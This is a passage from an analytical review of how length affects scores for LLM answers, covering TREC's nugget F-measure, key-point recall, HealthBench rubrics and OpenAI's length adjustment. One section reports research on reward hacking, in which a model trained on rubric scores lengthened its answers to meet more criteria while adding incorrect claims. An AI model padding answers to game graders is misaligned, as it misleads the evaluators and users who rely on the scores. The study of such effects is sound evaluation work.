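The organisers of TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dealt with this problem two decades ago. They ran a pilot with 25 questions and eight systems to score answers to definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?". Voorhees explains in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* that an assessor read all the answers to a question, listed the nuggets of information about the subject, and marked as vital those that a good definition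 had to include.

Voorhees rejected recall as the only score because a system could get full marks on every question by returning the entire document collection. Precision was the obvious measure to add, but it requires counting all the concepts in an answer, which assessors in an earlier trial had found unworkably difficult. Voorhees asks, for example, how many concepts are in a phrase about somebody who "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". She used length as a crude approximation of precision, reasoning that people would prefer the shorter of two definitions containing the same concepts.

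TREC adopted this method in its 2003 question-answering track, where definition questions were one of three separately scored types, according to Voorhees (2003), in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*. Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, give the official formula. Suppose an answer contains r of the R vital nuggets and a non-vital ones, and is l characters long, not counting spaces:

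recall = r / R

allowance = 100 × (r + a)

precision = 1 if l < allowance, and 1 − (l − allowance) / l otherwise

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

An answer may use 100 characters for each nugget it contains, and its precision falls once it exceeds this allowance. Above the allowance, the expression for precision simplifies to allowance / l, which is the number of nuggets per hundred characters, an early form of information density. β sets how many times more important recall is than precision. TREC used 5 in 2003, a value that Voorhees calls arbitrary.

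Non-vital nuggets increase the length allowance but not the recall. They are meant to neither help nor hurt a system's score, although a system that states them in fewer than 100 characters each has some allowance left for other text. In Voorhees's example, the assessor's list for Christopher Reeve had six nuggets, three of them vital. One system's answer contained two vital nuggets and one non-vital one, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. The answer also included the fragment about *Rear Window* and the meaningless phrase "the name attraction", neither of which matched anything on the list, but its precision was still 1 because the whole answer was only about 170 characters long.

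Applying the formula to the kettle answers shows how much depends on β. Assume that all five key points are vital and that a word has five characters on average:

| Answer | Characters | Recall | Precision | F, β = 1 | F, β = 3 | F, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| B | 750 | 1.00 | 0.67 | **0.80** | **0.95** | **0.98** |
| C | 1,875 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

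B ranks first in every case, which it does not do under precision, recall or F1@K. But its lead over C shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08 as β rises from 1 to 5, even though C is two and a half times as long.

The reason is easier to see after some algebra. If every nugget on a list of n is vital, and an answer containing m of them uses at least its full allowance, the formula becomes:

F = 100(β² + 1)m / (100β²n + l)

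The length l now appears once, added to a constant. For a list of five nuggets, the constant is 500 characters if β is 1, 4,500 if β is 3, and 12,500 if β is 5. The difference in length between B and C is small compared with 12,500 characters. The formula also shows how long an added nugget can be and still raise the score. For one of answer A's missing steps, the limit is about 270 characters with β = 1, 1,600 with β = 3, and 4,270 with β = 5. The last limit is roughly 850 words, while answer A is 60 words long.

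*TREC2003 QA at BBN*, by Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel, shows that this generosity affected scores in practice. The team submitted a very simple baseline to TREC 2003 alongside its real system. The baseline took sentences mentioning the subject from the top 1,000 search results, skipped any whose words had mostly appeared already, and stopped once the answer passed 4,000 characters. It scored 0.49, beating every other entry except the three from BBN's real system, the best of which scored 0.555.

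Even that lead may have been luck. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that two systems' scores on a 50-question test had to differ by at least 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. The best BBN entry was also long, averaging 2,059 characters. Hildebrandt and colleagues' best entry averaged 620 characters and scored 0.309, which still put their group eighth out of 25.

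Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the baseline's success: systems for answering definition questions were still immature, and the recall-heavy formula "was 'fooled' by the long answers". Their calculations give some support to the second. Perfect precision on every answer would have raised their best entry's score only from 0.555 to 0.614, whereas perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797. But a long answer scores well only if it contains the nuggets, and the baseline must have found many that other systems missed, so both explanations are probably partly right.

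TREC reduced β to 3 in 2004. For a 4,000-character answer that contains all five listed nuggets, this lowers the score from 0.79 to 0.59. With β = 1, the score would be 0.22.

The pilot gives a reason for caution about setting β to 1. When Voorhees put less weight on recall, a system averaging 165 characters per answer ranked first, and the wordiest, averaging 1,237, ranked last. But the assessors had given their highest overall marks to two systems averaging 936 and 1,121 characters. A high β agrees better with those marks. However, overall marks are similar to holistic preferences, which tend to favour longer answers, so choosing β to agree with them could bring back the bias that the allowance was meant to remove.

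Whatever the value of β, TREC's measure penalises a false statement only for the characters it takes up, just as it does a true statement that isn't on the list. The score passes the padding test only for answers that stay within their length allowance. Beyond it, padding lowers the score, so the measure favours shorter answers among those that contain the same nuggets.

### Checks for an effect of length

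Newer measures often omit a length penalty, so it is more important to check how length affects them. Qi and colleagues plotted recall against answer length for several models, in bands from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000. For some models, recall was nearly proportional to length. Qwen2-72B was an exception, and Qi and colleagues conclude that length alone doesn't determine the score.

This is a correlation across existing answers, so it can't show whether the longer answers deserved their scores. The models had been prompted to include as many important points from the documents as possible, and a model that did this well would write more. It is still a little worrying that recall rose in proportion to length, because recall should level off as an answer runs out of listed points to cover, unless the longer answers were to questions that suited the models better.

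Qi and colleagues also tried adding a form of precision, the share of the points in an answer that are on the list. GPT-4o scored 0.323 for precision, and Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model with slightly shorter answers, scored 0.337. GPT-4o was well ahead on recall, at 0.579 to 0.434. Averaging the two measures for each answer cut GPT-4o's lead from 0.145 to 0.025. Qi and colleagues think this may reduce a bias towards longer answers. But they attribute GPT-4o's low precision to its tendency to add knowledge that wasn't on the list, and some of that knowledge may have been true and useful.

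The evidence on whether WIMPE resists length bias is more favourable but rather indirect. Yu and colleagues took answers to questions about hotel reviews, grouped them by length, and measured how well WIMPE's scores agreed with a ranking of the answers by quality. In the groups where length had little relation to the ranking, WIMPE agreed with it better than three other LLM-based measures did. They take this as a sign that WIMPE could reduce length bias.

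GPT-4o produced the ranking, and a holistic ranking by a language model is an awkward standard for judging length bias, even though two doctoral students agreed with over 85% of a sample. The analysis also covers only one of the ten datasets. More importantly, agreement with a ranking doesn't show how WIMPE's score responds to length. A more direct check would be to run the padding test and count how often GPT-4o awarded marks it had previously withheld. With perfect matching the count would be zero, so any higher count would reveal a bias in the matcher.

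WIMPE's importance weights don't seem to explain its results either. Yu and colleagues repeated their comparison on three datasets, this time weighting all points equally. The correlation with the ranking fell from 0.545 to 0.540 on finance questions and from 0.338 to 0.333 on multi-document questions, but rose from 0.582 to 0.592 on meeting summaries. Any advantage WIMPE has over the other measures must therefore come mostly from checking specific points, which ordinary key-point recall also does.

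### Making some additions costly

WIMPE also has a penalty for contradictions. GPT-4o checks whether the answer contradicts each scoring point, and the penalty is the weighted share of points contradicted. Answer B would be penalised if it ended by saying that there is no need to rinse the kettle. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar idea into the score itself. For each key point, a model trained to compare statements estimates the probability that the answer entails it and the probability that the answer contradicts it. The score is the first probability minus the second, averaged over the key points.

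With a rule like this, adding text can lower the score, but the penalty applies only to statements that contradict a point on the list. If answer C's five mistakes are all about the chemistry of limescale, none contradicts a descaling step, so C loses no marks. Yu and colleagues report their penalty separately and leave it out of their combined score, which is 80% weighted recall and 20% an overall mark. A rubric can also deduct marks for any irrelevant or invented material.

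### What the list leaves out

Key-point recall gives no credit for a correct and useful point that isn't on the list. TREC reduced the risk of leaving out such points by pooling answers. Assessors saw the answers from all the systems together, without knowing which system had written which, and drew up the list from these answers and their own research (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005). They could therefore include a worthwhile point that only one system had found. New points from systems evaluated after the list was final get no credit.

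A list of key points taken from one reference answer reflects the habits of that answer's writer. In the hotel reviews that Yu and colleagues used, the reference summaries usually gave the majority opinion and omitted the occasional complaint. Some models included the complaints, and this mismatch counted as a fault in WIMPE's error analysis, though a traveller might well have wanted to know about the complaints. The list favours the shorter answer here only because the reference writer left them out.

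Which points are vital is just as much a matter of opinion. For the question "What is Bausch & Lomb?", the TREC assessor treated the company's revenue, number of employees and presence in 50 countries as vital, but not the location of its headquarters. Hildebrandt and colleagues thought the headquarters mattered more than the number of countries. They also point out that an answer with every non-vital nugget and no vital ones would score zero, although it might still be of some use to a reader.

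A fact can even become surplus during a conversation. In 2004, TREC grouped its questions into series, each about a single subject. The last question in each series asked for other interesting things about the subject, and assessors excluded from the list anything an earlier question had covered. Franz Kafka's birthplace, for example, would have been surplus by then because an earlier question had asked for it.

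Some questions have no fixed set of points. Fan and colleagues give the examples of a request for a joke based on words that sound alike and a request for a reply to a friend who has been under a lot of pressure lately. Each has many good responses, which may have hardly any content in common. A list of points from one reference reply would penalise a good alternative, and a longer reply would have a better chance of hitting the listed points by accident.

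For this reason, MinosEval uses key points only for what Fan and colleagues call factoid questions, which require particular facts or narrowly limit what a good answer can contain. Only about 35% of the 1,643 questions in their four datasets were factoid questions. For the others, a language model writes five sample replies, ranging from excellent to bad, and then ranks the real answers using the samples as a guide. The samples may make the model's standards more consistent, but the result is still a holistic preference, with no list of key points for checking whether a longer answer added anything.

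Sorting the questions also introduces errors. GPT-4o normally sorts them, and MinosEval's rankings agreed more closely with human rankings on all four datasets when people did the sorting instead. Many ordinary questions probably belong in both groups. For example, someone who asks how to tell an elderly parent to stop driving needs some tact as well as a few facts about licences and medical checks, and only the facts would fit on a list.

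## Do rubrics pay for length or for content?

Rubrics seem to reward mostly content, but longer answers usually contain more of what a rubric lists, so scores tend to rise with length. Deductions for faults offset this less than one might expect. A study of exam answers found that a wordy model scored about the same as a terse one, while two medical studies found that longer answers scored higher. These results look contradictory mostly because the studies compared different things.

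### How HealthBench scores an answer

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle health conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation, OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points, positive for something a good answer should do and negative for a fault.

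An LLM judge takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. "Meeting" a negative criterion means committing the fault. The score is:

score = total points of all criteria met ÷ total points of the positive criteria

In one example from the documentation, a woman with type 2 diabetes says that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria:

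| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Says how to monitor for safety | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Advises asking a clinician about doses | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives too technical an explanation | −2 |

The positive criteria total 22 points. A short answer that explains only the reason for insulin and how to monitor blood sugar scores 12/22, or 0.55. A longer answer that meets all four positive criteria scores 1.00. If the longer answer also invents a statistic and uses jargon, it loses ten points and drops to 0.55. The two answers then have the same score, although the short one ignores the patient's fear of needles and the longer one may mislead her. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that adding up criteria like this assumes that each contributes independently and linearly to quality.

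### What deductions can and cannot stop

Suppose a model could add one more sentence to an answer. The sentence has probability q of meeting a new positive criterion worth w points, and probability r of committing a new fault that costs v points. If the positive criteria total P points, the expected change in the score is:

(qw − rv) / P

If no negative criterion applies, a sentence is worth adding whenever it has any chance of earning a point, just as with key-point recall. If one does apply, the sentence is still worth adding unless its expected deduction exceeds its expected gain. For the short answer about insulin, a sentence with a 10% chance of satisfying the needle criterion is worth adding unless it has more than a 7.5% chance of containing something invented.

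A deduction also applies only once. An answer that invents one statistic loses the eight points, and if it invents five more, it loses no more points. Answers B and C to the kettle question would lose the same number of points under a single criterion for false statements, although B makes one mistake and C makes five. A deduction for digressions would discourage the first irrelevant paragraph but not later ones. Only 360 of HealthBench's conversations, about 7% of the total, test whether a model matches the level of detail to the user's needs.

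Deductions probably work best against specific, foreseen mistakes. One HealthBench criterion penalizes answers that list a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal, which a judge can check easily. A criterion that penalizes any factual error is much harder to use, because the judge has to know which statements are wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a rubric can list facts and disclaimers that should appear, but can hardly list every way an answer can become bloated, tangential or subtly false.

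They used a language model to sort criteria by whether each one requires something to be present or absent. Criteria that require presence carried 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench and 90.2% in RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Those that require absence, which include general checks for correctness, carried 22.5% in HealthBench and 8.6% in RubricHub.

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared answers to the same 500 medical questions from eight successive versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it trained on rubric scores. When a version gave a longer answer to a question, it tended to meet more of the criteria for presence, with a correlation of +0.525. Reminders to see a doctor and similar disclaimers had a correlation of +0.421, and specific factual statements had a correlation of +0.374. For the criteria for absence, the correlation was −0.005.

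The number of incorrect claims rose as the answers grew, so the last figure doesn't show that longer answers were no worse. Meeting the criteria for absence had a correlation of only −0.078 with the number of incorrect claims. These criteria gave no credit for length, but they also missed most of the errors that came with it. All the answers came from one model during training, so the correlations may not apply to ordinary differences between models. Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's answers fell from an average of 683 tokens to 364 after such training.

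Awarding points for avoiding a fault, instead of deducting them for committing it, doesn't change the incentives for any one question. In the insulin example, a blank answer would get 10 of 32 points for committing neither fault. Every other answer would also score higher or stay at 1.00, but the ranking would be the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues rescored HealthBench this way, the untrained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.474. Rubric scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even if the criteria are identical.

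### Checklists and general scales

People use "rubric" for two different things. One is a checklist of what an answer to a particular question should contain, as in HealthBench. The other is a general quality scale, which uses the same headings for every question and leaves the judge to decide what they mean in each case.

Ansari and colleagues' medical judges, who favoured longer answers, used general scales for accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality and verifiability. They judged how completely each answer addressed the question without a list of what a complete answer would include. Each judge also saw all eight answers at once, so the longest may have set the standard for the rest.

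The difference of 0.59 points per doubling of length was for single questions. In simulated consultations between a clinician and a patient, it was between 0.68 and 1.23, depending on how many turns of the conversation the judge saw. These figures are presumably out of 5, because Ansari and colleagues define the overall score as the mean of the five marks. But they also report totals out of 25 and don't restate the scale beside the length results. If the figures were out of 25, the effect would be a fifth as large relative to the scale.

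The five headings seem to have made little difference to which answers the judges preferred. When the same judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without headings, these rankings agreed with the ones made with headings on 91.5% of pairs. This evidence is indirect, because the judges didn't have to rank answers by their marks, but it suggests that a score on general scales may be close to an overall preference split into five parts.

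### The exam study

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested checklists on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from chemistry to civics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort, for six answers per question. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. For most questions, the rubric included the official answer, and for many it also included criteria with several levels of credit. To check the grading, Lin added an empty answer sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 0.990.

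Among answers to the same question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74, depending on the judge. But length alone does not explain the scores. Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520, yet their average scores were practically equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Luna's score also rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort with almost no change in average length. At high effort, Luna beat Sonnet by 0.055 with fewer than half as many characters.

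Lin's explanation is that an answer covering more of the rubric is usually both longer and better, whereas the extra characters in a wordier style cover no more of the rubric and so don't raise the score. An invented example shows how both patterns can occur together. Suppose three terse answers to a question have 220, 230 and 240 characters and score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, while three wordy answers have 500, 520 and 540 characters and score 0.71, 0.81 and 0.91. The rank correlation between length and score is +0.71. Among the terse answers, each additional 10 characters goes with a 0.10 higher score, but the wordy answers average 290 more characters than the terse ones and score only 0.01 higher.

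This explanation may be incomplete. Lin describes the result as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. That usually happens because the groups contain different mixes of cases, but here both models answered all the same questions. If every question counts equally, the wordy model's average lead on a question must equal its overall lead, which was close to zero. The correlation could also arise if the wordy model won most questions narrowly and lost a few badly, in which case length might still raise scores slightly on most questions. Luna's large improvement without writing more is also slightly at odds with the idea that better coverage takes more characters. Lin doesn't report a breakdown by question, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

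The study has other limits:

- Luna and Sonnet differ in more than length. If Sonnet's answers were slightly weaker in content and the judges gave a small bonus for length, the averages would also come out equal.
- With average scores near 0.87, most answers had few marks left to gain.
- The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another, whatever guidance the judges had. Essays offer plenty of room for padding, so this is where a test of length would have been most useful.
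- No human marked the answers, so the judges could share a bias that none of the comparisons would reveal.

Lin also removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When judges lost the criteria and levels of credit but kept the official answer, where there was one, scores rose by only 0.016 and the judges agreed about as well as before. When the official answer was removed too, scores rose by 0.074, and reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, fell from 0.888 to 0.628. Judges therefore seem to depend mainly on the statement of what a correct answer contains, which general scales lack. Lin reports the length results only for the full rubrics, so it is unclear whether judges also began to favour longer answers once the official answer was gone.

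### Changing length by prompt

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, came closer to an experiment on length because they varied the length of the same model's answers. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, includes 852 short clinical scenarios and 365 cases built from real laboratory reports, all in Chinese. Physicians wrote a weighted checklist for each scenario or case and linked the checklist's medical claims to passages in guidelines and other sources.

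The score is the share of available points that a model earns, except that an answer with any listed safety-critical error gets zero for that case. Adding a risky sentence therefore puts more points at risk than it would in HealthBench, because a listed error removes every point the answer has earned. But models seldom made these errors. In the laboratory cases, they incurred only 4.5% of the available penalty points on average, so the rule probably did little to discourage long answers.

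For a third of the cases, Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for a concise interpretation, an ordinary one or a detailed one. Between the concise and detailed versions, the median length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen. Scores rose with length for both models and both kinds of case. The increases per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

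| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Short scenarios | 0.079 (0.056–0.104) | 0.042 (0.024–0.060) |
| Laboratory cases | 0.052 (0.033–0.071) | 0.057 (0.033–0.083) |

The average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters is large compared with some of the gaps between models. On the short scenarios, the models ranked second, third and fourth out of ten scored 0.453, 0.448 and 0.442, so a few hundred extra characters could have changed their order.

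Zhao and colleagues then adjusted all ten models' scores, subtracting 0.058 for every 1,000 characters above a typical length and adding the same amount for every 1,000 below it. The adjusted and original rankings correlated at 1.00 for the laboratory cases and 0.93 for the short scenarios. Most visibly, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456, replacing it in second place.

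Length therefore had a clear effect on scores but explained little of the ranking. How much it affects the ranking depends on which models are compared. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), KMed-31B ranked ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the hard version of HealthBench, but fell behind both after OpenAI's length adjustment. Its answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

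Zhao and colleagues note that the increase of 0.058 reflects the prompt's combined effect on length and content, since a model asked for a detailed interpretation will normally include more findings and recommendations.

Some of the extra credit may also have gone to content the prompts didn't ask for. About a quarter of the criteria for the laboratory cases required an answer to state the relevant clinical rule and name a source for it, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. The ten models earned only 16.5% of the points for these criteria. A detailed answer is more likely to include a guideline, so it could gain points without interpreting the case any better. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable, but asking for the source in the prompt might be better. The length results cover only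 the total score, so they don't show how much of the increase came from these criteria.

### Rubric, task or study design?

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also seems to support the view that checklists are neutral to length, although it tests image captions rather than answers to questions. Its checklists cover 1,038 detailed images. A caption that misses any essential fact scores zero, and otherwise its score is the share of error-prone details it gets right. Caption length correlated with score at −0.079 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not statistically significant, and at +0.172 for Kimi-K2.6. Wei and colleagues conclude that their scores don't reward verbosity.

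| Evidence | Kind of rubric | Comparison | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Checklist | Answers to the same question | Rank correlation of +0.60 to +0.74 |
| Lin | Checklist | Two models' averages | Almost none |
| Zhao and colleagues | Checklist, zero for critical errors | One model under three prompts | +0.058 per 1,000 characters |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Checklist | Versions of one model on the same question | Correlation of +0.512 over all criteria |
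| Ansari and colleagues | General scales | Answers to the same question | +0.59 per doubling |
| Wei and colleagues | Checklist, zero for missing essentials | One model's captions of different images | Correlations of −0.079 and +0.172 |

The kind of rubric doesn't explain the disagreement, since checklists produced both positive and near-zero results. Checklists might still reduce the effect of length, but a rough comparison shows little sign of it. In Med Evidence Bench, Qwen3.8-Max gained about 0.05 for each doubling of length, or around 16% of its average ordinary score of about 0.33. In Ansari and colleagues' study, 0.59 is about 15% of the average mark of 4.04, if both are out of 5. The two studies used different questions and models, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A fair test would grade the same long and short answers with both kinds of rubric.

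The task probably explains part of the disagreement. Lin's exam answers had already earned most of the marks, while the ten models in Med Evidence Bench scored between 0.182 and 0.658 on the two kinds of case, so longer answers could gain many more points. This would also explain why the benefit of length seems to level off. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that its developers tested on 525 conversations from HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench based on clinicians' own chats. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those of 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers say that the shortest answers left out required content. But different conversations may call for different lengths, so these averages don't show whether lengthening a particular answer would raise its score.

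Study design best explains why the results differ. Every comparison of answers to the same question found that longer answers scored higher. The studies that found almost no link between length and score compared two models' averages or captions of different images. The captions are particularly weak evidence, because a crowded image needs a longer caption and also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Those mistakes could cancel out any gain from length, so a longer caption of the same image might still score higher.

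Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data. Across all questions, answers that met more criteria seemed to have no more incorrect claims, or even fewer, because hard questions led to both low scores and many errors. Among answers to the same question, those that met more criteria had more incorrect claims. The within-question comparison was more reliable here, whereas Lin used the comparison between models to correct it. Neither comparison is always right, since pooled results also depend on how hard the questions are, and differences between models can have many causes.

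The results as a whole fit the idea that rubrics reward the criteria an answer covers, and that length helps only if the model uses it to cover more of them. But they would also fit a judge that sometimes gives long answers credit they haven't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models on medical answers. GPT-4o-mini gave credit the panel would not have given in 10.3% of its decisions, and GPT-OSS-120B, which also graded Med Evidence Bench, did so in 4.8%. Often the answer met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. As with key-point matching, long answers probably get more of this false credit. Physicians checked the grading of Med Evidence Bench on ordinary answers but not on the concise and detailed versions, so it isn't clear whether the judge became more lenient as answers got longer. None of the studies in the table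 includes the padding test, which would show how much credit comes from length alone.

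## Can length be subtracted from a score?

The effect of length can be subtracted from a score, but the amount to subtract is an estimate, and it includes some credit that longer answers earned by being more complete. Some comparisons between models come out the same under almost any reasonable length penalty, while others depend on the penalty's exact size.

A correction of this kind is a length adjustment, and the score before the correction is the unadjusted score.

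### Adjusting a win rate

The best-known early version is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The length-controlled version fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model that wrote the answer, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate.

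In a hypothetical example, the regression predicts log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning) and adds 0.1 for a model's quality and 0.5 for the extra length of its answers. The predicted win rate is about 65% for the answers as they are and 52% at equal length.

Hu and colleagues, who proposed the split between desirability and information mass, took a different approach in AdapAlpaca. Each instruction has several reference answers in different length ranges, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range. This avoids estimating how much length affects the score, but it doesn't penalize a model for writing too much. An 800-word answer to a question that needs 80 words is compared with a reference of about 800 words.

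Both methods need an opponent. A rubric score doesn't have one, so the adjustment has to apply to the score itself.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI described such an adjustment in its April 2026 paper on HealthBench Professional. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which gave shorter and longer answers from the same model, and fitted a straight line to the relationship between length and score. The slope of the line, c, is the average number of points that each additional character earned. If s is the unadjusted score out of 100 and L is the length of the answer in characters:

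adjusted score = s − c × (L − 2,000)

An answer of exactly 2,000 characters keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI began reporting adjusted scores in the GPT-5.5 system card, with a different slope for each version of the test:

| Version | Penalty per 500 characters | Penalty for a 4,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
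| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that even the best models found difficult. Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed were important.

A verbosity setting can change an answer's content as well as its length, as can the prompts that Zhao and colleagues used for Med Evidence Bench.

Because the adjustment is a straight line, a model's average adjustment depends only on its average length, so anyone can check it from the published figures. A model that writes 500 characters on an easy question and 5,500 on a hard one therefore loses the same number of points as a model that writes 3,000 on both. The first model will presumably earn a higher unadjusted score, so the adjusted score still rewards fitting the length to the question.

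### From first place to last

The GPT-5.5 card includes a striking reversal. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 had an unadjusted score of 64.2 and GPT-5 had 63.1. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5, so the penalties were:

GPT-5.1: 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 = 13.3

GPT-5: 2.99 × (2,904 − 2,000) / 500 = 5.4

The adjusted scores are 50.9 for GPT-5.1 and 57.7 for GPT-5, so a lead of 1.1 points becomes a deficit of 6.8.

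This result doesn't depend much on the slope. GPT-5.1's answers were 1,318 characters longer than GPT-5's and scored 1.1 points higher, so any penalty above 0.42 points per 500 characters would give GPT-5 the higher adjusted score. OpenAI's penalty is seven times as large, so GPT-5 would still score higher even if most of the extra credit for longer answers were deserved.

The same calculation is possible for later models, using the figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. The last column gives the penalty per 500 characters at which each model draws level with GPT-5.1:

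| Model | Unadjusted | Average length | Adjusted | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 1.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 1.48 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score of these models and the lowest adjusted one. It falls below GPT-5.4 only if the penalty is at least 2.18, about 73% of OpenAI's figure, so that result is much less secure than its fall below GPT-5. If a third of the points that longer answers earn were for things patients or clinicians would want to read, a penalty for the rest would be about 2.0, and GPT-5.1 would stay ahead of GPT-5.4. The verbosity experiment can't show the real share, because it measures only the total effect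 of asking for longer answers.

This uncertainty also affects claims about progress. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol performed better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Hard. Sol's length-adjusted score was higher (33.1 versus 31.5), but its unadjusted score was lower (31.1 versus 33.8). Its answers were 538 characters shorter on average, so Sol is better only if the right penalty is more than about 2.5 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's penalty is 3.92, so the claim may well be true.

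The improvement on HealthBench Professional is much easier to accept. Sol's unadjusted score was 64.1, compared with 57.2 for GPT-5.5. Its answers were also about 600 characters shorter, so no penalty for length could reverse the improvement.

### Why the Consensus penalty is so small

The penalty for Consensus is a fifteenth of the one for HealthBench. One possible reason is that its criteria cover essentials, which even a short answer includes. Another is that scores are already so high that a longer answer can raise them only slightly.

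The second explanation can account for most of the difference. The next table uses the average unadjusted score of the five models in the GPT-5.5 card, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 itself, and compares each penalty with the points those models had yet to earn:

| Version | Average unadjusted score | Points left to gain | Penalty as a share of those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 60.4 | 39.6 | 7.6% |
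| HealthBench Hard | 37.2 | 62.8 | 6.2% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.7 | 4.3 | 4.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.6 | 48.4 | 3.0% |

By this measure, Consensus is no longer unusual. Its penalty is somewhat smaller than those for HealthBench and Hard, and larger than the one for Professional. The comparison is rough because the models OpenAI used to fit the lines may have had different averages, and the highest achievable score may be below 100.

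The two explanations also overlap, since scores may be close to the ceiling because short answers already cover the essentials. Testing a weak model, with a Consensus score of perhaps 60, at several verbosity settings would help to tell them apart. A steep rise in its score with length would suggest that the ceiling is the better explanation, and little change would suggest that the nature of the criteria is.

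Consensus may be close to length-neutral for current models, but it also distinguishes poorly between them. Unadjusted scores stayed between 94.7 and 96.4 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

If the room left for improvement does determine the slope, a fixed penalty will become too large as models improve. OpenAI used the same four penalties for GPT-6 Astra in September as for GPT-5.5 in April. On HealthBench Professional, Astra's unadjusted score was 68.2 and GPT-5's was 51.0, so the points left to gain had fallen from 49 to 32. An extra 500 characters may now earn less on that benchmark than the 1.47 points OpenAI subtracts for them.

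### Other developers' models

The developers of KMed-31B, the medical model whose ranking on HealthBench Hard changed after adjustment, applied OpenAI's penalties to four models. One was Gemma-4-31B-IT, the general-purpose model from which they built KMed-31B. These are the scores without extended reasoning:

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
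|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |

KMed-31B improved on Gemma by 18.9 points on Hard before adjusting for length and by 6.8 points after. Its medical training therefore seems to have helped, but OpenAI's formula would predict almost two-thirds of the apparent gain from longer answers alone.

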